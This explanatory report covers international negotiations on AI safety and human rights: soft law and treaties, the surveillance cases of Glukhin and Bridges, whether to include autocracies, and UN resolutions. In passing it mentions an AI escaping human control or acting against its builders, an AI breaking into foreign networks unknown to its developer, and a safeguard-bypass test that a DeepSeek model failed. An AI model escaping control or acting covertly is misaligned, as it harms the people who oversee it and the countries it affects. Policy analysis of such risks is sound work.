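# International diplomacy on AI safety and human rights: negotiating with autocratic states and banning abusive uses

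## What governments are negotiating about

Since 2019, governments have tried to agree on international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) through the United Nations, the G20 group of large economies, a series of summits and regional bodies such as the Council of Europe. Their texts range from short declarations to a treaty. One aim is AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from systems that fail, that people misuse or that escape human control. The other is to protect human rights, largely by restricting or banning uses such as mass surveillance. The talks are hard partly because some of the governments whose agreement matters most, above all China's, run the kinds of systems that rights advocates want to ban.

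### Safety and human rights

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a marked crossing. This was a clear safety failure, because nobody wanted the outcome and any government would want the fault fixed. Diplomats now worry about much larger versions of the problem. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) lists common fears, including that AI will make biological and nuclear weapons easier to obtain and that a "superintelligence" will act against the interests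 of the people who built it.

The human rights problem looks different because it can arise even when the technology works. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was then facing prison. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later with the help of face-recognition cameras. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. The cameras had helped police find the right man in a city of more than twelve million people.

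Sometimes the two problems coincide. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, because software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shop's security footage. The technical error caused the rights violation, so better software would have prevented both, but it would not have helped Glukhin. Suppose that cameras compare 20,000 marchers with a national identity database and misidentify one in a hundred. The police then have 200 wrong names. If engineers cut the error rate to one in ten thousand, only two names are wrong, and the police have a nearly perfect register of who attended.

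Governments disagree about what "safety" means, which complicates negotiations. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, restrict chatbots from producing content related to the "subversion of state power". Klein and Patrick judge that China regulates AI mainly to control information rather than to protect individuals. A government that defines safety this way can sign a pledge on safe AI and treat censorship as a way of fulfilling it.

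### What binds a state, and what does not

Most of what governments have agreed on AI is soft law, meaning declarations, principles and recommendations that states endorse without taking on a legal duty. A treaty does create legal duties, but only for states that consent to it, usually by first signing and then ratifying it. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature that is subject to ratification does not bind the state to the treaty. It shows that the state is willing to continue the process, and it obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state accepts the treaty as law by ratifying it. For a treaty among many countries, a state typically completes ratification by depositing a formal document with a central keeper such as the United Nations (Bradley, *Treaty Signature*,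 2011).

How a meeting adopts its text also matters. Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if no participating state formally objects. This gives every government a veto and tends to limit the wording to what the most reluctant government will accept. Majority voting removes the veto, but the states whose conduct is at issue may vote against the text. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, with Russia and India among the four against.

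The treaty that bears most directly on surveillance is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1976), which protects privacy, expression and peaceful assembly. China signed it on 5 October 1998 but has not ratified it, according to the Covenant's page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, which records accessions up to November 2025. Saudi Arabia has neither signed nor ratified it. Russia and the United States are both parties.

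China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and never renounced it, but has not ratified it. When China signed, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepted in *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights* that human rights are universal, but added that "the specific conditions of each country" also count. In 2004 the ministry spoke of a working group on ratification, according to *China Announces Formation of "Working Group" on Ratification of the ICCPR* by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2004), a US government body. More than 30 states raised ratification at China's UN review in 2013, according to *UN Treaty Bodies and China* by the advocacy group Human Rights in China. In *Why China Should Unsign the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, the legal scholar Margaret Lewis (2020) proposed that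 other governments stop pressing for ratification and ask China to withdraw its signature instead. Her proposal makes some sense, because a government that signs a treaty and leaves it unratified for decades gets some credit while giving up very little.

Even a state that fully ratifies a UN human rights treaty rarely faces a court. Committees of independent experts monitor these treaties by questioning governments and publishing findings, but they cannot enforce the findings, and they hear complaints from individuals only where the state has agreed to it. States can also opt out of parts of a treaty. Human Rights in China's *China and CAT* sets out two reservations China has made to the Convention against Torture, which it has ratified. China refused to recognise the monitoring committee's power to investigate alleged torture, and it rejected the clause that would let another state take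 a dispute to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. UN experts can still write to the government about alleged abuses. A UN Human Rights Council (2018) compilation records that they sent China 70 such letters during one review period and that the government answered 49.

Democracies also limit how human rights treaties can be enforced against them. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it declared the main provisions "not self-executing", so people cannot rely on them directly in American courts. Europe is the main exception, because the European Court of Human Rights issues binding judgments against members of the Council of Europe. Russia left the court's jurisdiction in September 2022.

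### The test for an interference with rights

Governments may limit privacy and free expression if they can justify the limit. The Covenant requires limits on expression and assembly to have a basis in law, serve one of a short list of purposes, and be necessary. It forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, but in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994) the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, held that such interference must also be necessary in the circumstances and proportional to its purpose. Lawyers usually divide the test into legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality, and a measure that fails any one of these is a violation.

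Take a camera network that identifies everyone at a protest.

Legality requires a published law precise enough for people to foresee when police may scan a crowd, whose faces they may look for and how long they may keep the records. A general power to maintain order is not enough. In March 2018, South Wales Police used live face recognition at a protest outside an arms fair in Cardiff, and one of the protesters, Ed Bridges, sued. Britain's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force had acted unlawfully because its rules let individual officers decide too much, including whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

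The requirement of a legitimate aim is easier to meet. Preventing violence counts as a legitimate aim, while finding out who opposes the government does not. But almost every government will cite public order, so this requirement seldom decides a case by itself.

The test of necessity is whether something less intrusive would work. Officers could watch the crowd for violence and later search the footage for the one person who threw a bottle. It is hard to see why they would need the names of the other 19,999. Proportionality then requires weighing what the police gain against all the harm, including people staying home next time because they expect the cameras to identify them. Marchers still have a right to privacy in the street, and the Human Rights Committee accepted in General Comment No. 37 (2020) that face recognition can infringe the privacy of people at a public gathering.

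A network that identifies everyone would therefore fail the tests of necessity and proportionality under almost any national law. A system that searched for a few suspects in serious crimes, under published rules and with a judge's approval, might pass.

In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights applied much the same test to Glukhin's arrest. It had strong doubts about the quality of the Russian law but assumed, for the sake of argument, that the police were trying to prevent crime. It still found a violation, because he had protested peacefully, committed at most a minor offence and endangered no one. Russia had left the European Convention ten months earlier, and the ruling was unlikely to change police practice in the Moscow metro.

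### Which governments count as autocratic

An autocratic state is one where voters cannot remove their rulers through free elections and independent courts and media do not effectively check those rulers' power. Most of the figures people cite about autocracy come from two yearly surveys.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, uses the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts to sort countries into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom of expression and association, or enough fairness in the vote, to count as democratic. An electoral democracy meets those conditions, and a liberal democracy also protects civil liberties and has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues,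 2026) counted 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, 35 of them closed, and 87 democracies. Because some countries are close to the line between autocracy and democracy, the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105.

Freedom House, a US-based organisation, gives each country a score out of 100, based on 25 indicators. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) rates 88 of 195 countries Free, 48 Partly Free and 59 Not Free. China scores 9, Russia 12 and the United States 81.

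| | V-Dem type, 2025 | Freedom House score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 9 |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 12 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 62 |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | 65 |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 81 |

The surveys agree on China and Russia but differ on some countries in the middle. V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy, while Freedom House rates it Partly Free. The choice of survey therefore affects which countries a rule excluding all autocracies would cover. Under V-Dem's classification, the rule would exclude seven of the G20's nineteen member countries: China and Saudi Arabia, which are closed autocracies, and Russia, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Türkiye, which are electoral autocracies. Indonesia and Mexico are close to the threshold for democracy. Classifications also change over time. In 2025, V-Dem stopped classifying the United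 States as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years.

Regime type also does not reveal who uses the contested tools. Police in Cardiff and Detroit, both in democracies, used them, and even the European Union's AI Act, which bans several uses outright, lets police use biometric identification for what Klein and Patrick describe as a narrow list of crimes. Bridges won in a domestic court and the police obeyed the ruling, a remedy Glukhin did not have in practice. South Wales Police rewrote its rules and later resumed using the cameras.

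### How the OECD's principles became the G20's

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly rich democracies that does not include China, Russia or Saudi Arabia. It adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Japan, an OECD member, held the G20 presidency that year and hosted the G20's trade and digital economy ministers, including those of China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. The ministers attached the OECD's text to their joint statement as "G20 AI Principles", and the G20 leaders welcomed that statement at Osaka later that month.

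The principles cover both safety and human rights. AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their life, and those who build and run them should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Notably, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia endorsed the second phrase, and other governments have been able to quote it to them since.

The G20 (2019) *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* commits governments to little. It describes the AI principles as "non-binding". The ministers supported the first section, which is addressed to "AI actors" and "stakeholders", but only took note of the second, which tells governments what to do. They left "AI actors" undefined, so a police ministry could claim that the duty to respect human rights falls on companies. They promised to protect privacy "consistent with applicable frameworks", which a government can read as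 meaning its own law. They banned no use of AI and created no body to monitor compliance.

A year later, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, the digital ministers extended their support to both sections. Each country undertook to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", according to the text Eye of Riyadh published as *G20 Digital Economy Ministers Agree to Realize Digital Technologies*. That qualification weakens much of what the extension added. Glukhin's case illustrates how little force the principles have. Moscow police arrested him less than three months after Russia's ministers first endorsed them, and he could not invoke them in court.

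### Main events, 2019 to 2026

After several years of scattered principles, late 2023 brought what Klein and Patrick call a "flurry of activity", and the pace has not slowed much since.

- May 2019: The OECD adopts its AI principles.
- June 2019: G20 ministers endorse principles drawn from the OECD's.
- November 2021: UNESCO's 193 member states adopt a recommendation on the ethics of AI.
- October 2023: Xi Jinping announces China's Global AI Governance Initiative.
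- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, with China present.
- March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a US-drafted resolution on AI by consensus.
- May 2024: South Korea co-hosts the second AI summit, in Seoul.
- July 2024: The General Assembly adopts a Chinese-drafted resolution on building AI capacity.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI treaty for signature.
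- February 2025: The EU's first bans on AI uses begin to apply.
- February 2025: The United States and Britain decline to sign the Paris summit's declaration.
- July 2025: China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization.
- August 2025: The General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- July 2026: Date the General Assembly set for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva.
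- November 2026: Date of the review conference to which the expert group on autonomous weapons was due to report.

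## Deciding whether to include autocratic governments

A government that wants international rules on AI first has to decide whom to invite. Under a consensus rule, every participant has a veto, so the choice of participants affects what can be agreed. Some negotiators want every state present because an AI disaster could start anywhere. Others expect autocratic governments to weaken the human rights commitments and then ignore whatever they sign. Whether to include them depends largely on what the talks are about.

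### The case for inviting everyone

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Accidents with AI, and deliberate misuse of it, can harm people in other countries.
2. At least one autocratic state can build AI close to the frontier.
3. A state outside an agreement can undo the restraint of the states inside it.
4. Rivals need a way to warn each other when something goes wrong.

Ordinary software already spreads harm across borders. In June 2017, hackers released the NotPetya malware against Ukrainian companies. The United States and Britain identified the hackers as Russian military. Within hours the malware disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and it also reached Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company.

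China is the autocratic state with near-frontier AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in which the American AI company argues for tighter limits on China, describes it as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories trying to reach the frontier. It says the United States leads by "at least several months". Chinese laboratories also often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which lets anyone run the model and remove its safeguards. American companies achieve little by training their models to refuse questions about pathogens if an equally capable Chinese model is free to download.

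Nuclear history shows the need for warnings. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and aides activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. An AI system that breaks into foreign networks without its developer's knowledge could also look like an attack, and the government responsible would need a contact in the affected country to explain what had happened.

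Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, make the case for cooperation in *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* (The Diplomat, 2024). They want governments to decide which safety standards should be international and which each country can set for itself, and to ask developers when they would slow down or pause. They do not discuss surveillance. Their argument gives a reason to cooperate on dangers that the Chinese government also fears, which do not include camera networks that identify protesters.

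### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, each have a 2% risk per year of causing an AI disaster, and complying with an agreement cuts a state's risk to 0.5%. If the two states' risks, *a* and *b*, are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

| | A's risk | B's risk | Chance of a disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Only A joins | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
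| Both join and comply | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Both join, B has an even chance of cheating | 0.5% | 0.5% or 2% | 1.7% on average |

Over ten years, the chance of a disaster is about 33% with no agreement and 10% if both states comply. An agreement is worth having even if the partner has only a 50% chance of complying, because the annual risk would be 1.7%, well below the 2.5% that state A can reach alone.

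That holds only if A gives up nothing to get B's signature. Suppose B insists on weaker terms, under which compliance cuts a state's risk to 1% instead of 0.5%. The yearly total is then 2.0% if B complies and 3.0% if it cheats, or 2.5% on average. This is the same total A would get by keeping the strict terms and leaving B out.

The calculation omits several other things. The two risks may not be independent, because a flaw in one widely copied model could cause disasters in both countries. B might have made its systems safer anyway out of self-interest, in which case the agreement achieved less than the calculation suggests. An agreement could also do harm if B exploited A's restraint to race ahead. If cheating raised B's own risk above about 3.5%, A would be better off leaving B out. Nobody knows the real percentages. The calculation also counts only disasters, so a government could use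 face recognition to help jail thousands of people without changing any number in the table.

### Objections, and how far the replies go

Inviting a repressive government to a summit lets its leaders be photographed with elected ones and appear responsible. One more meeting adds little to the standing of China and Russia, though, because they are already permanent members of the UN Security Council. Hosts can also limit the ceremony, for example by holding a working session between two countries' model testers, which brings little prestige to either government.

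The damage to legal texts could last longer. In *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), the law professor Tom Ginsburg considered how international law would look if authoritarian governments had more influence over it. He argued that they favour looser cooperation, negotiated settlements and rules that help regimes survive. One of his examples is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members, led by China and Russia, promise to help each other against "terrorism, separatism and extremism", terms broad enough to cover peaceful opponents who have fled abroad. However, those governments wrote that promise without any democracy taking part. Excluding them from other talks would not have prevented it, whereas democracies can at least argue and vote in negotiations open to all states.

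Critics also fear that autocratic governments will interpret "safety" to mean the safety of the regime. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, reports that a major 2024 Communist Party policy document linked AI safety to public security and national security. He takes this as a sign that Chinese leaders treat catastrophic risks seriously. It may be, but "public security" is also the name of China's police ministry. The best protection is for agreements to name specific hazards. A promise to stop models from helping anyone make a biological weapon is much harder to use as a justification for censorship than a promise of "safe AI".

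Another problem is that no free press or independent court can check an autocratic government's promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he makes a partial exception for biological weapons. "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks", he writes, citing the existing treaties against such weapons as a precedent. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Western governments learned much of the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

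Supporters of engagement can answer that inspectors may partly replace journalists and judges. American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy its intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty, though the country had neither a free press nor independent courts. This argument applies to AI only to the extent that inspectors can find something comparable to count. Otherwise, an agreement with an autocratic state depends mostly on that state's interest in keeping it.

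Finally, safety talks might leak useful technology, since a method for finding dangerous abilities in a model can also help its developers improve them. Singer wants governments to screen technical exchanges for this reason, but he thinks that emergency contacts and shared research on verification, which Western and Chinese scientists have jointly proposed, are unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities. Anthropic's account also suggests that diplomacy is a minor channel. Anthropic attributes Chinese laboratories' progress partly to gaps in export controls and to "distillation" (training one model on the outputs of another), neither of which requires governments to meet.

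### Talks with everyone, with or without human rights

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) proposes inviting every major power and leaving human rights out. She starts with a danger shared by every government, an autonomous AI escaping control, which she compares to an alien invasion. Her Global AI Treaty Organisation would watch for the development of human-level AI, set basic safety requirements and respond to crises. Its members would include large companies as well as states. She points to technical bodies such as the engineers' association IEEE, which in her view cooperate better because they do not discuss values. Once the organisation existed, members could add optional agreements on other subjects.

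Her scheme would probably attract more signatures than one that mentioned surveillance. Rights commitments seem less likely to follow, because a government that joined on condition that nobody raised human rights would have good reason to refuse them later.

Bayer's enforcement plan also raises the issue of human rights. It would control advanced AI through a central register of application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a model. The organisation could suspend the access of anyone who broke its standards, while member states handled enforcement. Bayer accepts that some governments might use this power for other purposes and suggests regional agreements to stop them. But an autocratic government would welcome a lawful way to cut off a newspaper's or opposition party's access to AI. A body that can control who uses the technology needs rules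 about rights, even if its purpose is purely technical.

The United Nations has mostly kept human rights in its texts on AI while inviting all countries to join. Under UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which China accepted, governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, defends working through such institutions. It criticizes him for never mentioning the UN and argues that firm American support could give international law real force. A state can endorse universal texts like UNESCO's and then ignore them, as it can with the G20's principles.

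### A coalition of democracies first

Amodei wants democracies to organise among themselves before they bargain with anyone else. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described a coalition that secures its supply chain, develops powerful AI quickly and keeps chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the technology's benefits to countries that support its strategy. Under this plan, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually do better to accept the offer than to compete. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues likewise urged the United States to work with allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI.

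*The Adolescence of Technology* connects this plan to banning abusive uses. Amodei wants democracies to outlaw the use of AI for mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, then use that example to build an international taboo. He suggests that the worst cases should count as crimes against humanity. The domestic bans should come first, because a democracy that uses AI to monitor its own protesters can hardly lead a campaign against the practice.

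In June 2026 Amodei returned to the subject in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warning that governments were relying on a "slow and rickety policy apparatus". Domestically, the essay proposes independent testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks, according to Ryan (2026) in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei also called for democracies to share supply chains, deny adversaries access to them and tighten controls on chips.

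Amodei took the idea to the G7 group of rich democracies at a closed lunch in Évian, France, on 17 June. He told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing". *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the coalition but that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

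President Macron, the host, told reporters after the summit that the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he said the aim was partly to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. Ministers were to finish the work in September. None of the summit's nine joint statements was devoted to AI, but the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable, resilient growth* (2026) gave finance ministers and central bank governors a task relating to frontier models.

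The summit also exposed two weaknesses in the plan: its membership and its dependence on Washington. Macron described the partner countries at the AI discussion as "other democracies", but they included Egypt, which Freedom House rates Not Free, and India, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy. *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit* (Nusca, 2026) notes that the US government had just imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models. Macron responded that a single government could "turn off the switch" for everyone, a risk that allies take on if they accept American leadership.

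The companies had their own reasons for wanting uniform rules across their largest markets. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises leaders to accept the offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering and which can blacklist countries that fall short. The founders were helped by their control of the banks everyone else needed, and the task force later admitted Russia, China and Saudi Arabia. A group of democracies can therefore write the rules first and widen its membership later.

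The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the coalition strategy. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that if democracies race for human-level AI, China will race too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because he expects developers to build such systems before they know how to control them, so both sides would lose no matter who finished first. He proposes that each country adopt binding safety standards for its own protection, as countries do for drugs and aircraft, and halt development of human-level AI until someone can show that it is controllable. The United States and China could then harmonise their standards and press other countries to follow.

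Anthropic claims that a bigger lead for the United States and its allies would reduce the pressure to race. It thinks tighter controls could put them 12 to 24 months ahead, and that talks with China would go best from that position. It cites evidence that Chinese laboratories are poor partners for now. As of 2025, only three of thirteen leading laboratories there had published any safety evaluations. When a US government centre tested models using a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Those figures are as much a reason to start talks as to distrust the laboratories.

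The two sides disagree partly about whether it would be worse to lose control of AI or to let an autocracy dominate with it. Amodei takes loss of control seriously but denies that theory alone shows it to be inevitable or even probable. They also disagree about how China's government would react. Events so far fit Tegmark's prediction somewhat better. After several years of American chip controls, Chinese laboratories are still close behind, and China's government has shown no interest in the bargain Amodei describes. Anthropic would answer that nobody has properly tried the strategy, because the controls have gaps.

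### Separate tracks for safety and rights

A government can also negotiate on safety with its rivals and on human rights with any willing state. Britain, for example, discussed frontier risks with China in 2023 and signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which covers human rights, in 2024. Singer recommends "carefully scoped" talks with China on catastrophic risks but acknowledges that China's rules on AI-generated content conflict with British commitments to free expression.

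Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors in Britain and China gave this approach some theoretical support in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that misunderstanding causes more of the distrust between East Asia and the West, and real disagreement less, than people often suppose. Western accounts of China's social credit system, for example, often exaggerate how unified it is. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors also argued that countries can cooperate on some areas of AI without agreeing on all of them, and can accept the same practical rule for different reasons. Their suggestions include translating key documents and exchanging researchers.

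This is convincing for a shared rule on testing models but less so for surveillance, where the parties often understand each other well. Moscow's police knew that Glukhin was a peaceful protester, and better translation would not have changed what they did.

Holding safety and rights talks separately also carries a political risk. Ministers may focus on the safety talks because rivals attend them, and leave the rights talks to countries that already agree. A government can guard against this by refusing to trade concessions on one for gains on the other. For instance, it should not drop sanctions over surveillance in exchange for a hotline.

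### The row over inviting China to Bletchley Park

In September 2023, the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The confirmation came just after newspapers revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. He denied it, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In October, the former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied in a speech that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

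Sunak then limited China's invitation to part of the summit. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister, spoke at the opening session, and China signed the summit's declaration on AI risks. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies. They agreed on government testing of new models, but China was not part of that agreement.

Most of the feared harms did not occur. The declaration still mentioned human rights, and a general discussion of risks offered little technology to steal. China did gain some prestige, and Singer reports that its leaders have repeatedly praised the summit since. The benefits are harder to establish. Singer, who thinks the invitation was right, points to growing concern about catastrophic risks among Chinese officials and scientists afterwards, but they had their own reasons to be concerned. Judging by Anthropic's figures on published evaluations,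 the invitation had changed practice in Chinese laboratories only a little two years later. On this evidence, the invitation carried little risk and brought a modest benefit. Truss's objection would have been stronger if Sunak had also given China a place in the testing agreement.

### Russia and the Gulf states

Britain also invited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to Bletchley, and neither invitation caused a row comparable to the one over China's. V-Dem classifies all three countries as closed autocracies, so the argument in London was at least as much about rivalry with China as about repression.

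The Gulf states matter because of their computing power. Amodei lists non-democratic countries with large data centres as a separate risk, though a smaller one than China. These countries do not train frontier models, but their governments could seize the equipment and run such models for their own purposes. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department nevertheless authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two firms, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. A safety agreement that excluded the Gulf governments would leave out the owners of this equipment. The Gulf states' need for American chips also gives Washington leverage, which it lacks with China, to demand inspections and limits on use.

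Britain, which was backing Ukraine against Russia's invasion, did not invite Russia to the Bletchley summit. Russia has no frontier AI laboratory, so its absence matters little in talks about testing the most advanced models, but much more in talks about cyberattacks or military AI, because Russian forces use both against other countries. Russia can also use its vote at the UN to start negotiations that democracies do not want.

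### The UN Cybercrime Convention

Russia refused to join the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, and wanted a UN treaty instead. In December 2019 the General Assembly approved a Russian-drafted resolution to begin work on one by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. The United States and the members of the European Union voted against it. The Budapest Convention was in effect written by a coalition of democracies and later opened to others, and its success did not stop Russia from starting a second treaty.

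The democracies then joined the negotiations and influenced the treaty. Russia's 2021 draft included crimes related to "extremism" and incitement to "subversive" activities. The final list of crimes mostly covers hacking, fraud and sexual abuse. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran moved to delete a clause that forbids interpreting the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights. Delegates rejected the motion by 102 votes to 23, with Russia and India voting for it. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus that December.

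The treaty has three main safeguards. Article 6, which contains the clause Iran wanted to delete, requires states to apply the treaty in line with their human rights obligations. Article 24 calls for limits on police powers, including proportionality and independent review, but leaves much of the detail to national law. Article 40 lets a state refuse to help with a prosecution if it has substantial grounds to believe the purpose is to punish someone for reasons such as their political opinions.

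Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, campaigned against the treaty, and technology companies criticised it too. Their main complaint is that it covers far more than hacking. States must help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Vietnam, which hosted the signing, punishes "anti-state" publications with five to twelve years. Suppose its police want a blogger's emails. French officials can refuse under Article 40 if the emails are on a server in France. Officials in another autocratic state may also refuse to hand over emails stored there, but they have little reason to. Ginsburg feared something close to this, a universal treaty that helps governments pursue critics across borders.

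The case also shows the limits of the other approaches. Leaving human rights out, as Bayer recommends for AI safety, would have removed the articles that allow a refusal. Separate tracks could not have worked, because police powers were the subject of the treaty. They would not work for a treaty on face recognition either, for the same reason.

The treaty opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and gained 72 signatories at the ceremony, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, as well as Britain, France and the European Union. The United States and India did not sign. The treaty takes effect after forty ratifications, and autocratic states can supply many of those. Democracies that ratify it will have to decide whether to refuse each request, because Article 40 permits refusal but does not require it.

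## Negotiating at the United Nations

A government that wants every state to take part in negotiations will probably end up at the United Nations. The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each, and countries without an AI industry can help write the text there, as they can in few other places. A speaker at a United Nations session in July 2026 said that American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

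The Assembly is slow, though, and its resolutions are only recommendations. In September 2024 governments agreed to hold a yearly discussion of AI, and the first one opened almost 22 months later. A majority vote is also a risky way to pass a text on human rights, because autocracies slightly outnumber democracies in V-Dem's count.

### How a resolution passes

One government, or a small group, writes a draft and invites all delegations to "informals", closed meetings where diplomats go through it paragraph by paragraph. China held four rounds of consultations on its 2024 resolution, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). Towards the end, the sponsor often sets a deadline and treats the text as agreed unless someone objects by then. Most of the bargaining happens during this process and leaves no public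 record, so outsiders rarely learn who took out a phrase.

The sponsor then submits the draft, and the UN publishes it with a list of co-sponsors. Other states can add their names until the Assembly acts. Co-sponsoring creates no legal duty, but undecided governments take a long list as a sign that the text will pass. Some drafts go straight to the full Assembly, while others go first to one of its six main committees, which recommends them to the Assembly. Every member state also has a seat on each committee.

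Sponsors of a resolution hope it will be adopted without a vote. Any state can demand a recorded vote, and then a simple majority of those voting yes or no is usually enough to pass it. A single government can therefore prevent unanimity but cannot block the text, though it could under a strict consensus rule. Sponsors still weaken their drafts to avoid a vote, since a recommendation gets most of its authority from the number of governments that support it.

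### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States moved first, proposing the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually cited as resolution 78/265. The draft had 55 sponsors when the UN circulated it on 11 March, including the United Arab Emirates, Equatorial Guinea and Uzbekistan but not China, Russia, India or Saudi Arabia. The Assembly adopted it without a vote ten days later, and by then China was one of 123 co-sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

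China followed in July with UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the United States supported.

| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Co-sponsors | 123 | More than 140 |
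| Subject | Safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Helping developing countries build and use AI |
| Human rights | A paragraph of its own, with a call to stop using some systems | Rights "must be respected"; no call to stop using anything |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The texts overlap more than one would expect from rival sponsors. The American one has a long paragraph on training, funding and infrastructure for developing countries, which helps explain the support it received. Both include a call for rich countries to share technology "on mutually agreed terms", so no company has to share anything it would rather keep.

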